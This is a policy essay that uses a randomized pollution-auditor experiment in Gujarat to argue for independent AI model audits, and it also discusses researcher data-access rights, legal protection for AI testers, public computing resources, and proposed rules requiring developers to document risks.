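The strongest experimental evidence for any of these safeguards comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who was required to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit often cost less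 than the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different auditing system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old system | New system |
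|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Engineering colleges took the repeat measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old system, so the researchers could measure how often auditors there misreported.

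The auditors' honesty depended on the system they worked under, since firms that worked under both in the same year reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. Those plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst polluters.

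Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants continued to choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the repeat checks. According to 3ie, which helped fund the research, the regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

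### What AI audits could copy

Developers choose most outside evaluators of AI and set their terms, an arrangement closer to Gujarat's old system. A regulator could instead collect fees from developers, assign the evaluators, pay them a flat rate, and have a second team repeat part of each evaluation on the same version of the model.

Random assignment is harder for AI evaluations because only a handful of groups can test the most advanced models, and a rule against commercial ties would disqualify some of them. The audit experiment had 34 firms available in its second year. Each new AI evaluator also learns secrets that a rival developer would value. Private groups could do the first round of tests and government institutes could do the repeat checks, much as the engineering colleges did.

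Repeat checks would also have to cover a larger share of audits than in Gujarat. An auditor there took many readings at many plants and could expect someone to check a few. If an AI evaluator does two audits a year and each has a 20% chance of being checked, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that neither is. With only a dozen or so AI audits a year, a regulator could check all of them.

A larger difficulty is that pollution has agreed units. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so the regulator can reward auditors whose readings match a second team's. Rewarding agreement would also work for AI tests with fixed questions and clear answers, but it would be a mistake for open-ended searches, where a good evaluator finds what others miss. If pay had depended on agreement, CAISI's experts would have had less reason to keep attacking ChatGPT Agent until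 their method worked.

Gujarat's plants also had reason to fear an accurate report. For AI developers, the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is only $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. Honest audits might still change developers' behaviour through bad publicity or lawsuits, but the Gujarat experiment didn't test that.

### Rights to data and protection for testers

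Independent researchers can ask questions that fall outside an auditor's contract, if they can get the data. Social media companies used to provide a lot of it, then withdrew it. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track what spread on its platforms. X told some academics to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Researchers who collected data without permission took a legal risk. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had used data collected this way to report a rise in hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year.

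Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a legal right to company data, so they don't need the company's permission. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask the company directly for public data. Since October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator, which checks their independence from commercial interests, their funding and their data security. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

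The Commission has begun to enforce the law, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing access to public data. There is less evidence on whether the right to internal data has improved research, because studies that rely on it have had little time to finish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the law an essential first step but expect late and faulty data to remain a problem, since outsiders often can't check what a company sends them.

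The law has limited value for AI research. A chatbot falls under Article 40 only as part of a designated service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold. But even if designation gave researchers a right to data about those users, it would not let them test a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

Outside researchers who test AI models have weaker protection. Someone who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison may break the developer's terms of service and lose her account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith and follow rules on disclosing their findings. Several developers already make similar promises for research on security flaws, but these may not cover research on bias or emotional dependence.

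American law offers researchers little protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime statute, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption from copyright law for AI testers. It reasoned that their difficulties came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

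### Public computing power

Universities that can't afford to train or run large models could use publicly funded computers. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers computing time and other resources from government agencies and companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it only partly reduces their dependence on industry. In the UK, Isambard-AI opened fully in Bristol in 2025 with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. California's SB 53 requires the state to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, with a report due by January 2027, but the legislature still has to fund it.

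Public computing programmes are tiny compared with the industry. If each of Isambard-AI's chips counts as one H100, the machine has about 0.03% of the world's AI computing capacity. That is too little to compete with a leading developer, but universities can still use it to train small models or study the inner workings of large ones that developers have released. No study has yet shown that access to public computers changes which questions AI researchers choose.

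### Fifteen goals for producing evidence

The safeguards above mostly protect research that someone has already decided to do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes fifteen goals for process rules that would make governments and developers produce evidence routinely.

| Type of goal | Goals |
|---|---|
| An institution | A government institute that studies risks and evaluates models |
| Documents from developers | Registration of advanced models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
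| Ways to use the documents | Full versions for regulators and redacted ones for the public; comparison with other developers' documents in court |
| Other measures | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

The documents are central because lawsuits, such as a 1981 case over the safety of one of Ford's cars, otherwise discourage companies from putting dangers in writing. If the law requires a risk assessment, a company that doesn't write one breaks the law. If a court can compare the assessment with those of other developers, it can also see whether one company did much less than the rest. For example, if three heater makers tested their products in cold rooms and a fourth didn't, the fourth would have to explain why.

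Casper and colleagues also checked how far seven jurisdictions had met these goals by February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Proposed only, in full or in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 |

No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents, and none fully required independent risk assessments. The American score is now out of date at state level, because SB 53 meets several of the goals in California, including whistleblower protection. The counts are also a poor measure of quality. Canada, the UK and the US each got full credit for having an institute, although the American and British institutes can't make a developer hand over a model.

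### Cost, secrecy, security and capture

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most expensive items, such as risk assessments. This is a fair reply for those companies but not for smaller developers that have made no such promise, so it depends on thresholds that exempt small firms. Good checks do cost more. In Gujarat, an honest audit cost nearly twice the going rate, and reports bought at the going rate had often been false.

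Companies also worry that documents will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but argue that legislators would then be acting on evidence, which is what advocates of evidence-based policy say they want.

Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who sees a document than to avoid writing it. The reanalysis of the Six Cities study shows that a trusted team can check confidential data without publishing them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure rooms like those used for US census data, where researchers can analyse records but can't take copies away. The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the researchers who saw the records.

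A full account of how a model helped testers with a weapon could also help an attacker, and a detailed description of a developer's security could help a thief. Casper and colleagues would require developers to document their security only in general terms. Personal data can also be misused. An academic used a Facebook app to collect data on tens of millions of people, which then reached the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Facebook had good reason to tighten access after the scandal, but the restrictions also shut out researchers who had done nothing wrong. Independent boards, rather than the company under study, could review and decide each request for access.

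The new bodies could also fall under industry influence. A pooled fund might appoint scientists who hope to work for developers, and a small group of licensed auditors might lobby for rules that require more audits. Separate committees, public declarations of interests, and repeat checks by people who don't compete for the same work make this harder. The Health Effects Institute's experience suggests that a fund for AI research should also not depend on yearly grants. A legislature could instead set a levy on developers for several years at a time, so that neither the companies nor the government could easily cut the money after an unwelcome result.
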